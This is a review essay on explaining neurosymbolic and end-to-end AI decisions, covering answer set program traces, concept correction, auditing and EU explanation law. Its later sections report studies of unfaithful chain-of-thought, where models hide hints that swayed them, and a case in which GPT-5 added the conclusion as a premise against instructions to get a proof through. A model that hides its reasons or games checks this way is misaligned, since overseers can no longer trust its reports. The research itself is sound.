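*An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a January 2026 survey by Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, reviews the methods for explaining answer set programs. Several of these methods could also shorten neurosymbolic traces, but the survey still lists concise explanations for large programs as an unsolved problem. Most of the methods shorten or simplify a single derivation, while selecting a few diverse witnesses reduces the number of derivations shown.

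The simplest method changes only the wording of the trace. With xclingo, programmers can attach a plain-language message to each rule, which replaces the technical reference in the trace. Another system, s(CASP), prints sentences of the form "this holds because". It also works with general rules without first writing out every instance, which can make its explanations more compact. Some researchers have begun to use language models to translate the output for non-experts, but even a fluent translation can introduce errors.

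Contrastive explanations leave out whatever the two outcomes have in common. In the survey's example, a program decides whether an old donkey will be sold or become a musician. Suppose the donkey is 25 and one rule bans musicians over 21. If a user asks why the donkey will be sold rather than become a musician, the explanation gives the rules that lead to the sale, the rule that would have made the donkey a musician, and the ban that would have to be removed. It omits the fact that the animal is a donkey, which is true either way.

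Interactive displays can hide details until someone asks for them. *Evonne* (2022), a proof viewer for ontologies, lets users collapse parts of a proof and specify which terms they already know. The best shortcut may not be in the trace at all. If a program can't colour a map with three colours, an expert might point out that four of the regions all border each other. This is much easier to grasp than a long record of failed attempts, but Eiter and colleagues note that nobody knows how to find such explanations automatically.

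In a neurosymbolic system, removal and clustering also raise the question of what happens to the probabilities. Suppose a network assigns a flower a probability of 0.8 for spiky leaves and 0.9 for a large head. For the habitat, it assigns 0.5 to water, 0.4 to mud and 0.1 to sand. If the three features are independent, the probability of a scent is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.648.

| Trace | Conditions shown | Product of their probabilities |
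|---|---|---|
| Most likely derivation | spiky, water, large head | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| With clustering | spiky, water or mud, large head | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 |
| With clustering and removal | water or mud, large head | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Clustering combines two derivations that differ only in the habitat, so the trace matches the probability the system computed. Removing the condition about spiky leaves makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. Even if every flower in the collection has spiky leaves, the network assigns a probability below 1 to this one having them, so the condition still affects the result. A developer who wants to shorten a probabilistic trace could therefore cluster freely among the values of a single concept, but should remove a condition only if the network gives it a probability close to 1.

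## What engineers and auditors can do with a trace

A trace can be useful even to people who can't use it to predict the system's next answer. An engineer may only want to find which part to repair, or an auditor to check whether a decision followed the rules.

One realistic case comes from an Italian manufacturer of electrical control panels, the cabinets of components that run industrial machinery. Inspectors check each finished panel against its schematic by hand. Barbara, Guarascio and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Compliance Checking of Electrical Control Panels*, describe a system that does this from a photo. A neural network locates and names the components, and an answer set program matches them with the components in the schematic. Two rules, slightly simplified here, then produce the result:

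```
absent(Type, ID) :- component(Type, ID, schematic), not matched(ID).
excess(Type, ID) :- component(Type, ID, photo), not matched(ID).
```

The system outputs a list of missing components and a list of components that should not be there. It gives no derivation and no probabilities, because the program treats everything the network detects as certain. This makes it simpler than DeepProbLog, but its users face the same problem when a result looks wrong.

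### Finding the fault

Suppose the lists contain an absent relay and an excess fuse. Because the program matches only components of the same type, both entries would appear if a worker installed a fuse instead of a relay, or if the network mistook a relay for a fuse. The inspector can tell which happened only by looking at the panel.

Barbara and colleagues trained the network on about 10,000 artificial images and tested it on 32 photos of real panels. Average precision was 0.954 and average recall 0.935. The network made mistakes in rare cases where the photo was badly taken, for example from the side, because the catalogue images used for training showed few angles. The program matched the components correctly in all the test images, so the system was as accurate as its network. The manufacturer would therefore know to improve the photos or the training images and leave the rules alone.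 They could locate the errors because they evaluated the network and the program separately, which a single end-to-end network would not have allowed.

The engineer can run a similar check on a single wrong answer by replacing the network's concepts with the true ones and running the program again. If the answer is now right, the rules were adequate for this case. If it is still wrong, the program has a wrong rule or lacks something it needs.

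| Fault | Example | Answer with the true concepts | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread concept | a 4 read as a 9 | right | the network or the image |
| Wrong or missing rule | no rule about pedestrians | wrong | the rules |
| Missing concept | no symbol for a fallen tree | wrong | the concepts and the rules |
| Deleted proof | Scallop answers 6 instead of 7 | right | the number of proofs kept |
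| Uncertain readings | two 3s with a reported sum of 7 | right | the network or the image |

The last fault is the hardest to find in a trace. With the two unclear digits from earlier, the system answered 7 although the most likely reading of each image was 3. If both images do show a 3, the network's first choices and the rules were correct, so an engineer checking those choices for a misread digit would not find one. She would have to compare the derivations of 6 and 7.

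Some tools also leave out the most important part of a derivation. According to Eiter and colleagues, xclingo connects a conclusion only to the facts that are true, while xASP2 also shows which facts the program assumed to be false. For the absent relay, an xclingo-style trace would show only one reason, that the schematic contains a relay. It would omit the condition that nothing in the photo matched the relay, because that condition begins with "not".

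### Correcting concepts and rules

Someone who notices that the network misread a concept can correct it and recompute the answer without rerunning the network. Marra and colleagues add that developers can use such corrections to fine-tune the network so it does not repeat the mistake on similar inputs.

The best-known early evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. They found that correcting wrong concepts at test time made the models more accurate at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. They used the true concept labels as corrections, so the experiments measured the benefit of perfect corrections.

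But even an accurate correction can make a right answer wrong. The network that reads a 4 as a 3 and a 5 as a 6 still gets the correct sum of 9. If a user corrects only the first digit, the program computes 4 + 6 = 10. The same can happen with the fallen tree, where the network gave 0.4 to a red light and 0.4 to a pedestrian. A user who correctly sets both to 0 lowers the probability of stopping from 0.64 to 0, and the car drives into the tree. Correction is therefore reliable only if the program gives the right answer for the true concepts and the user checks every concept that affects the result. When an accurate correction makes a right answer wrong, engineers should look for a reasoning shortcut or a missing concept.

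Users may also want to change how a model uses its concepts. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) tested this with computer-drawn scenes. Every scene in one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always gray in the training images. The test images had cubes of other colours, so a model that had learned to rely on gray would make mistakes.

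An ordinary image network reached almost 100% accuracy on images with the misleading colours but only 70.3% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues then gave it feedback about which objects in the training images were relevant. This raised its test accuracy only to 70.8%, because marking a cube as relevant does not show that its colour is irrelevant. A neurosymbolic model, which first described each object by its shape, size, material and colour, reached 81.7% on the test images before feedback. Feedback about which of these properties mattered raised its accuracy to 91.3%.

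They also tried a single general correction, that gray should never matter. Accuracy rose from 53% to 83.5% on the class with the gray cubes, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% across all three classes. Since the classes were equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied widely between runs, but engineers should still test a general correction on the cases it was not meant to change.

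The feedback came from the true class definitions, not from people, so it is unclear whether real users would have noticed the problem with gray. The part of the model that used the concepts was also a neural network, and its explanations were estimates of how much each property had influenced the answer. In a logic program, an engineer could find the condition "gray" in the rule and delete it. The other rules would stay the same, though conclusions that depend on the edited rule could change.

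### Asking what would change

A stored provenance formula can answer many what-if questions without the network. For independent facts, changing the probability of one fact *f* from *p* to *p′* changes the probability of an answer *q* by a simple amount:

$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = P(q) + (p' - p)\,\big[P(q \mid f) - P(q \mid \text{not } f)\big]$$

For the car, the probability of stopping was 0.92, and the difference in brackets was 0.8 for the red light. If the network had given the red light a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the probability of stopping would have been 0.92 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.60. The formula also shows how close a decision was. If the car stops whenever the probability of stopping is at least 0.5, the red light's probability could have fallen to 0.375 without changing the decision.

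The effects of several changes do not simply add up. Removing the red light lowers the probability by 0.72, and removing the pedestrian lowers it by 0.02. Subtracting both from 0.92 leaves 0.18, but the true probability with both removed is 0. To find the effect of several changes at once, the system has to evaluate the whole formula again, which is quick if it has stored a circuit. With digits, raising the probability of one reading also means lowering the others so that they still sum to 1.

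The answers depend on what each system recorded. Scallop may have deleted the proof that would still support a conclusion after a fact is removed, as in the example of the car's horn. DPNL stores no formula, so it has to repeat its search, though it can reuse the network's old outputs. In all of these systems, answering a question about a new rule requires running the program again.

Setting `red_light` to false in the formula shows how the program would respond to a different reading of the image. It doesn't predict what the car would have done at a green light, because a different image could also have changed the network's output for pedestrians. If the network had mistaken a pedestrian for a red light, a real green light would have made no difference. To find out what the car would have done, an engineer has to give the network another image.

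### Certifying that an answer obeys a rule

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to follow rules and enforcing them. Penalties during training only encourage compliance, while a shield checks each proposed action against a formal specification and can block it. For example, if a neural network controls a car, a shield can block any proposal to drive on when the concepts include a red light or a pedestrian. Developers can also use a shield during training to prevent the system from trying dangerous actions.

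A derivation can serve as a certificate for an individual decision, because anyone can rerun it. But the certificate covers only the reported concepts. If the shield enforces the right rule, the car can break that rule on the street only when at least one concept is wrong. Writing *e*ₖ for the error rate of concept *k*, we get

$$P(\text{rule broken}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{m} e_k$$

This limit holds even if the errors are not independent. With two concepts that are each wrong 1% of the time, the car breaks the rule in at most 2% of cases. The limit becomes less useful as the number of concepts grows. For a panel of 50 components, each misread 1% of the time, the limit is 50%. If the errors were independent, the network would still misread at least one component on about 40% of such panels.

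The error rates must also come from the system's operating conditions. When a full guarantee isn't achievable, Marra and colleagues suggest guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. The panel manufacturer could, for example, limit its guarantee to photos taken from the front. A probabilistic system's specification must also include a threshold. A shield that reacts only to probabilities above 0.5 will let the car pass a light to which the network assigned a probability of 0.4.

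Even with perfect perception, a specification can be weaker than its users think. Barbara and colleagues wanted to detect missing, misplaced and wrongly connected components. The published version of their program first matches as many components as possible, and uses position only to choose between matches of the same type. A relay in the wrong place therefore still gets a match and appears on neither list. Two empty lists guarantee only that the network found the right number of components of each type, but an inspector could easily think they mean the panel is correct.

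### What an auditor would need

An auditor may review a decision months later, after the developers have changed the rules and retrained the network. To reproduce the decision, she needs the original input, the network's outputs, and the exact versions of the rules, the network and the inference software. She also needs settings such as the number of proofs Scallop kept or the point at which ApproxDPNL stopped. She can then rerun the logic program on the stored outputs, and check that those outputs are genuine by running the old network on the original input.

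She would also need to see the alternatives the system rejected. For a probabilistic answer, she would need the runner-up and how much probability the record leaves out. The panel checker rejects alternatives too. If a schematic contains three identical relays and the photo shows two, the program compares neighbouring components and distances to select which one to report as missing, and the inspector sees only the relay it selected.

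Some systems do not produce proofs by default, but developers can often add them without rewriting the rules. Ye, Shindo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Meta-Symbolic Reasoning and Learning*, do this with a meta-interpreter, a logic program that runs other logic programs. It builds a proof tree as it proves a statement. Developers can replace it with an ordinary interpreter without changing the original program. An auditor would still need to know how the system computed its scores. Ye and colleagues' system uses a smooth approximation of the maximum to combine alternative derivations, so its scores are not exact probabilities of the answers.

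To check whether the concepts are accurate, someone has to label a random sample of real inputs and compare the labels with the network's outputs, including for cases where the final answer was right. No derivation can provide this evidence. If an auditor checks 300 images and finds no errors in a concept, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For the 21 concepts in the real driving task from rsbench, this would take 6,300 yes-or-no judgements. She has to repeat the check if the network is retrained.

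European law will give some auditors access to part of this material. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. A 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, extends the powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. The office directly supervises certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, among others. For the systems it directly supervises, it can demand access and explanations, order companies to retain data and documents, and appoint external auditors.

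The amendment also lists the kinds of expertise for which countries can approve organisations to assess high-risk systems. It has one code for symbolic AI and expert systems and another for machine learning on images and video. An organisation assessing a neurosymbolic system that reads images would presumably need approval under both codes.

### What European law requires of an explanation

People affected by a decision have different rights from auditors. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court's ruling of 27 February 2025 interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

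According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Just handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. A description of every step would not be enough either, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

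To see whether a derivation would meet these requirements, imagine a lender whose network reads bank statements and whose program contains this rule:

```
refuse(X) :- missed_payment(X), not steady_income(X).
```

For one customer, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a missed payment and 0.3 to a steady income. If these events are independent, the probability of refusal is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 0.5.

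The raw derivation would probably not satisfy the court. Most customers can't read logic programs, and a complete printout is close to the step-by-step description that the court found insufficient. A plain-language version would do better, such as "the lender refused because the statements appeared to show a missed payment and no steady income." This explanation would also describe the procedure actually applied if the system computed its answer this way, but not if someone constructed the derivation afterwards for a network that never used the rule.

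Even the plain-language version explains only part of the decision. The customer's personal data are her bank statements, and the derivation does not show which transaction the network classified as a missed payment. The stored formula can show that she would have been accepted if the network had assigned a steady income a probability above 0.44. But she would want to know whether being paid on the same day each month would have helped, and the lender would have to run the network on altered statements to find out.

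The lender might also object that the rule is a trade secret, especially because one short line could reveal its whole lending policy. According to the CJEU, the lender would then have to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers all but one category of the systems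 in the Act's Annex III, which includes areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may matter most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which of these systems count as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, no system counts as high-risk, so the right has no practical effect, as a European Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explained when the delay was still a proposal. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities,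 providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A derivation would explain only part of a loan decision. It could list the main conditions behind a recommendation to refuse the loan, but it wouldn't show what the bank employee did with that recommendation. Her screen would show the same derivation whether she checked each case carefully or accepted every recommendation without reading it, in which case the system in effect made the decision.

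## How these traces compare with explanations from end-to-end models

The end-to-end network that Manhaeve and colleagues tested in 2018 output only a sum, which explains less than any derivation would. But many end-to-end models in 2026 are large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also score how much each part of the input influenced an answer, or trace the computation inside the network. Anyone who claims that end-to-end models offer no clear derivation now has to account for all three kinds of explanation.

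### Attribution scores

An attribution method scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For the car, the pixels of a lit lamp might get high scores. Researchers compute these scores after the model has produced its output, so they are estimates of influence and don't show any steps from input to output.

Researchers test the scores by removing the highest-scoring words first and measuring how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied two versions of this test to Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each with 8 billion parameters. Its method follows influence from the question through the text the model has already written. On two sets of questions, this method beat simpler scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These results rank the methods but don't establish how close the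 better one comes to the model's actual computation.

Removing words also creates inputs unlike those the model saw in training, and it may react to them in unusual ways. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires faithful scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training covered. Logic programs avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs because their rules define a result for every combination of facts. The influence of 0.8 calculated earlier for the red light is exact, given the network's probabilities.

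Most people would need help to read raw scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents software that summarises them in plain language. The summaries matched the scores in 59 of 68 checks, but these checks can't detect scores that misrepresent the model.

Attribution also works on the network inside a neurosymbolic system. It could help an engineer find out whether the network based `red_light(img)` on the lamp or on the cars waiting at the line, which the derivation doesn't show.

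### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works towards an answer step by step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. But the answer need not follow from the text, so researchers have had to test whether it does.

In the most common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.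 For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9%. An earlier study using the same types of hint found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers may omit it because they are shorter.

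*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests treat an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. No short text can list everything that happened in a large network. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but the hint was the reason the answer changed, and a reader investigating a wrong answer would need to know about it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) avoids the dispute by counting omissions and false attributions separately. An omission leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution credits information that did not.

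Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, ten times each. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It correctly argued on the first question that India is in the northern hemisphere, but on the second it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

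Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's answers contradicted each other frequently and the contradiction fitted a general bias towards yes or no. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They also found that a model's internal state partly encodes the bias before the reasoning begins, which suggests that the contradictions don't arise only because different wordings lead the model to recall different facts. A low rate doesn't prove that the other explanations are faithful, because a model can be consistent for reasons it doesn't mention. A logic program that compares latitudes would use the same two numbers for both questions, so its answers could not contradict each other.

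In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B long before it was clear from the text, especially on easy questions that mainly require recall. On difficult science questions, the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured how much each written step contributes to the final answer. They gave Qwen3-4B invented facts that it had to chain together in two to six lookups, writing down the result of each. In a second run, they changed one fact so that one lookup gave a different result. They then copied the model's activations at that result into the first run and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new result implied.

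It did in 76.9% of cases. The more common test, which edits the written text instead, gave 88.2% and so overstated how much the model relied on its steps. Changing the internal representation of the original fact worked only 83% of the time, so the steps accounted for most of the effect this method can detect. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8%, and its rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. A logic program would score 100% on these lookups, because it can reach each result only through the previous one. The tasks were artificial and both models were small, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use for serious work.

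Checking whether the text and the network involve the same concepts is not a reliable substitute for such interventions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found that this agreement does not reliably show that the concepts drive the answer.

### Circuits inside the network

Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps of a network's internal computation. Researchers train a replacement model that approximates parts of the original network with many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to look for reasoning texts that don't match the computation.

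The graph resembles a derivation, but it describes the replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that a graph can be perfectly consistent and still mispredict the original model. The paper tested this on an image generator by switching off individual features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. It reports that accuracy was comparable to earlier work on a language model and that the graph predicted the strongest influences well. The 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

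Someone also has to name the features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that earlier work relied on people to interpret, ad hoc, the examples that activated each feature. Their system groups related features, has a language model describe each group, and scores the descriptions. This is the grounding problem in reverse, because the network learns a feature first and the name it is given later may not fit.

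### Language models that supply the symbols

Many recent systems combine the two approaches by having a language model turn the input into symbols for a program or solver. In the CLEVR system that misread a green cylinder as rubber, for example, Gemini described the objects and a program answered the question from the descriptions.

In 2025, *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* argued that a prompted model's written reasoning would have been a poorer guide to the mistake, because nothing guarantees that it is faithful. A current model would probably write that the cylinder looks like rubber, so a reader could spot the same mistake there, though neither that text nor the program's trace would explain why the cylinder looked like rubber. The program's advantage is that it had to use the listed material to get its answer, whereas a language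 model could have written "rubber" and reached its answer some other way.

*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) describes an earlier system that keeps the structure of a logic program but uses English sentences as its symbols. The system answers school science questions by turning each answer option into a statement and searching for a proof of it. It first looks for a supporting fact in a collection of about 9,000. If there is none, a language model proposes pairs of simpler statements that together should imply the original, and the system tries to prove those. It chooses the option with the best proof, scoring each proof by its weakest step.

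The leaves of the proof are facts that people wrote or statements from the question, but neural networks check whether each step follows. The networks accepted a proof that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, based on the premises that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can harm ecosystems. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proofs of correct answers and found 39 acceptable. Most of the other 11 were incomplete at one step.

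*Moxia* (Bruno, November 2026) describes a system that gives the language model much less to do. One problem asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. The model writes only the type of problem and two numbers, `n=7 k=3`. Ordinary code then calculates that the other four people can sit in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves four gaps, and that Pierre, Rosa and Thomas can take different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. It multiplies these to get 144 and records each step as it goes.

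Moxia answered 4,780 of 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark correctly, and 4,770 of these answers came with a derivation. It declined to answer the other 220. A separate component turns the record into prose and cannot add a step, so the explanation is faithful in the strict sense. But if the model had written `k=2`, the code would have derived 480 just as rigorously.

### Valid proofs of the wrong question

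When a language model translates text into a formal program, the weak point is capturing the text's meaning rather than recognizing concepts in an image. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separately measures the two ways a translation can fail. The program may not run, or it may run but state a different problem from the one in the text.

Errors that stop a program from running are easy to detect and have become rare in some models. On one set of logic puzzles in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), programs by qwen3-coder-next caused 1,257 execution errors, while gpt-oss-120b made three errors of any kind. Errors of meaning are harder to find, especially when the answer happens to be right, as *LOGICPO* (2025) notes.

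Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, studied these errors in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems from English into the language of the proof checker Lean and tried to prove or refute each problem's conclusion. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion requires another premise, that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. The answer matched the dataset, and Lean accepted the one-step proof, which contains no sign that the translation skipped the only inference the problem required.

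GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an extra premise, yet still answered "uncertain". When Kim and colleagues had the models translate first and prove later, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, although it had been told not to make changes. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined further, it added the conclusion itself. Comparing the two versions of the premises reveals such additions, but not a premise that was wrong from the start.

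When the models translated and proved in one pass, mistranslation seemed less common. A language model judged the translation faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers that had valid proofs. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so the dataset or the judge is probably wrong in many of these cases. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in one dataset, seven of them with contradictory premises. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) also argues that flaws in that dataset and another may have made language models look worse at translation than they are.

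Several groups have tried to catch or prevent errors of meaning:

- *FormalRx* (2026) sorts them into 28 categories and provides 7,030 examples for testing tools that diagnose them.
- *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) had two experts examine 100 formal statements. They distinguished cases where the model misunderstood the question from cases where it understood the question but expressed it wrongly in formal language. The paper's training method aims to reduce both.
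- *LOGICPO* translates the formulas back into English and measures how similar the result is to the original. This would probably miss the Olympic example, because the two sentences are so alike.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) adds checks before the proof. The system analyses the grammar of each sentence and looks for claims that are too general, such as "all animals are mammals". It also tries to prove a contradiction from the translated premises, since anything follows from contradictory premises. If the proof fails, a language model revises the explanation and the system tries again, up to ten times.

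With DeepSeek-V3, the share of explanations the system could prove rose from 41% to 95% on the easiest of three datasets and from 7% to 73% on the hardest. An earlier system reached 69% and 31%. But because the loop rewrites an explanation until the system can prove it, these numbers measure how often the system can find a provable argument for the answer, not how often the original explanation was sound or whether it described how a model had reached the answer.

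Moxia can also produce a Lean theorem for many of its answers, and Lean accepts the theorem for 3,142 of the 4,780 correct ones. The theorem assumes that the model read the problem correctly, and misreadings were common on everyday word problems outside MATH. When Moxia gave an answer, it was right 84.5% of the time on the GSM8K benchmark and 68.4% on GSM-HARD. Bruno writes that a misread problem is "solved faithfully and wrongly". Readers can catch some of these errors if the display puts each formal premise beside the sentence it came from.

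### Rules, coverage and accuracy

Moxia's derivations depend on 5,741 separate routes, all but 13 of which were written for one form of problem. Those 13 are general methods, such as solving an equation, and they produced 14.5% of the correct answers. Their share fell from 35% on the easiest problems to 5% on the hardest, so solving the hard problems depends almost entirely on someone having anticipated their form. Moxia usually gives no answer to a problem of a new form.

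Code can be wrong too. An early version of Moxia gave the probability of rolling more than 4 with a die as 0, because nobody had written a case for "greater than" and the code counted no matching outcomes. Bruno changed the code to return no answer for unknown conditions.

Language models can also write the rules, leaving people to check them. In 2025, *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* described the choice of symbols and program as the main unsolved problem. In its example, ChatGPT wrote the wrong program for a CLEVR question. Models have improved since then, but no one could write a complete rule for some tasks, such as judging whether a letter is polite. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system perform worse.

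Where a task suits rules, a program can improve accuracy. Bruno compared Moxia with the language model inside it, Qwen 2.5 7B, working alone with written reasoning:

| MATH category | Qwen alone, correct | Moxia, correct | Qwen alone, wrong answers | Moxia, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 86.6% | 94.9% | 159 | 0 |
| Number theory | 73.3% | 94.6% | 144 | 0 |
| Counting and probability | 66.7% | 96.2% | 158 | 0 |
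| Precalculus | 49.5% | 94.9% | 276 | 0 |

The comparison favours Moxia, because Bruno built the routes partly from the test problems. Qwen 2.5 7B is also far weaker than the best current models, so the gap would be smaller or absent with one of those.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered complex questions about family relationships and CLEVR scenes more accurately when it extracted symbols for a program than when it reasoned in text. NELLIE got 71.4% of one set of science questions right. Entailer builds similar proofs but ends them in statements the model classifies as true instead of facts from a collection. It got 48.7% with a model the same size as NELLIE's and 73.2% with a larger one. But separating translation from proof lowered accuracy in experiments by Kim and colleagues. On one dataset, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 85% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 87%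 to 76%.

### A partly faithful account of a more capable model

Defenders of end-to-end models can accept all of this and still prefer those models' explanations. The car's program has no symbol for a fallen tree, so its trace could only give a possible red light as the reason. A language model with a camera might write that a tree is blocking the road. Even if this text omits other influences, it names the real cause, which is more useful than a faithful trace that cannot mention the tree.

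There is also evidence that written reasoning is reliable when the model needs it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics questions they couldn't solve, together with clues to the answers. Some clues were obvious, while others took several steps to work out. METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. It found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Even when the reasoning didn't say that the model had used a clue, another model could almost always tell from the text.

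The texts were not reliably faithful by a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. But a derivation might not meet that standard either, since it leaves out where the network got its facts. And if the concepts are as poor as those learned from real driving images, a good written account could mislead people less often than a formally perfect trace.

One objection is that this reliability depends on the model having to write. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year, so more and more tasks will fall outside the condition METR tested. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledged that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

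A second reply is that a rejected loan applicant can't tell from a low average error rate whether the explanation in her letter is faithful. A language model could state the lender's rule perfectly even if its decision depended on something else. If a program applied the rule, she would only need to check whether the two concepts, a missed payment and no steady income, match her bank statements.

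How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Marra and colleagues note that explanations may be optional when people already have enough reason to trust a model. A driver who can see a tree ahead doesn't need proof that the car stopped because of it, but a lender that must apply the same rule to every customer needs a record showing that it did so.
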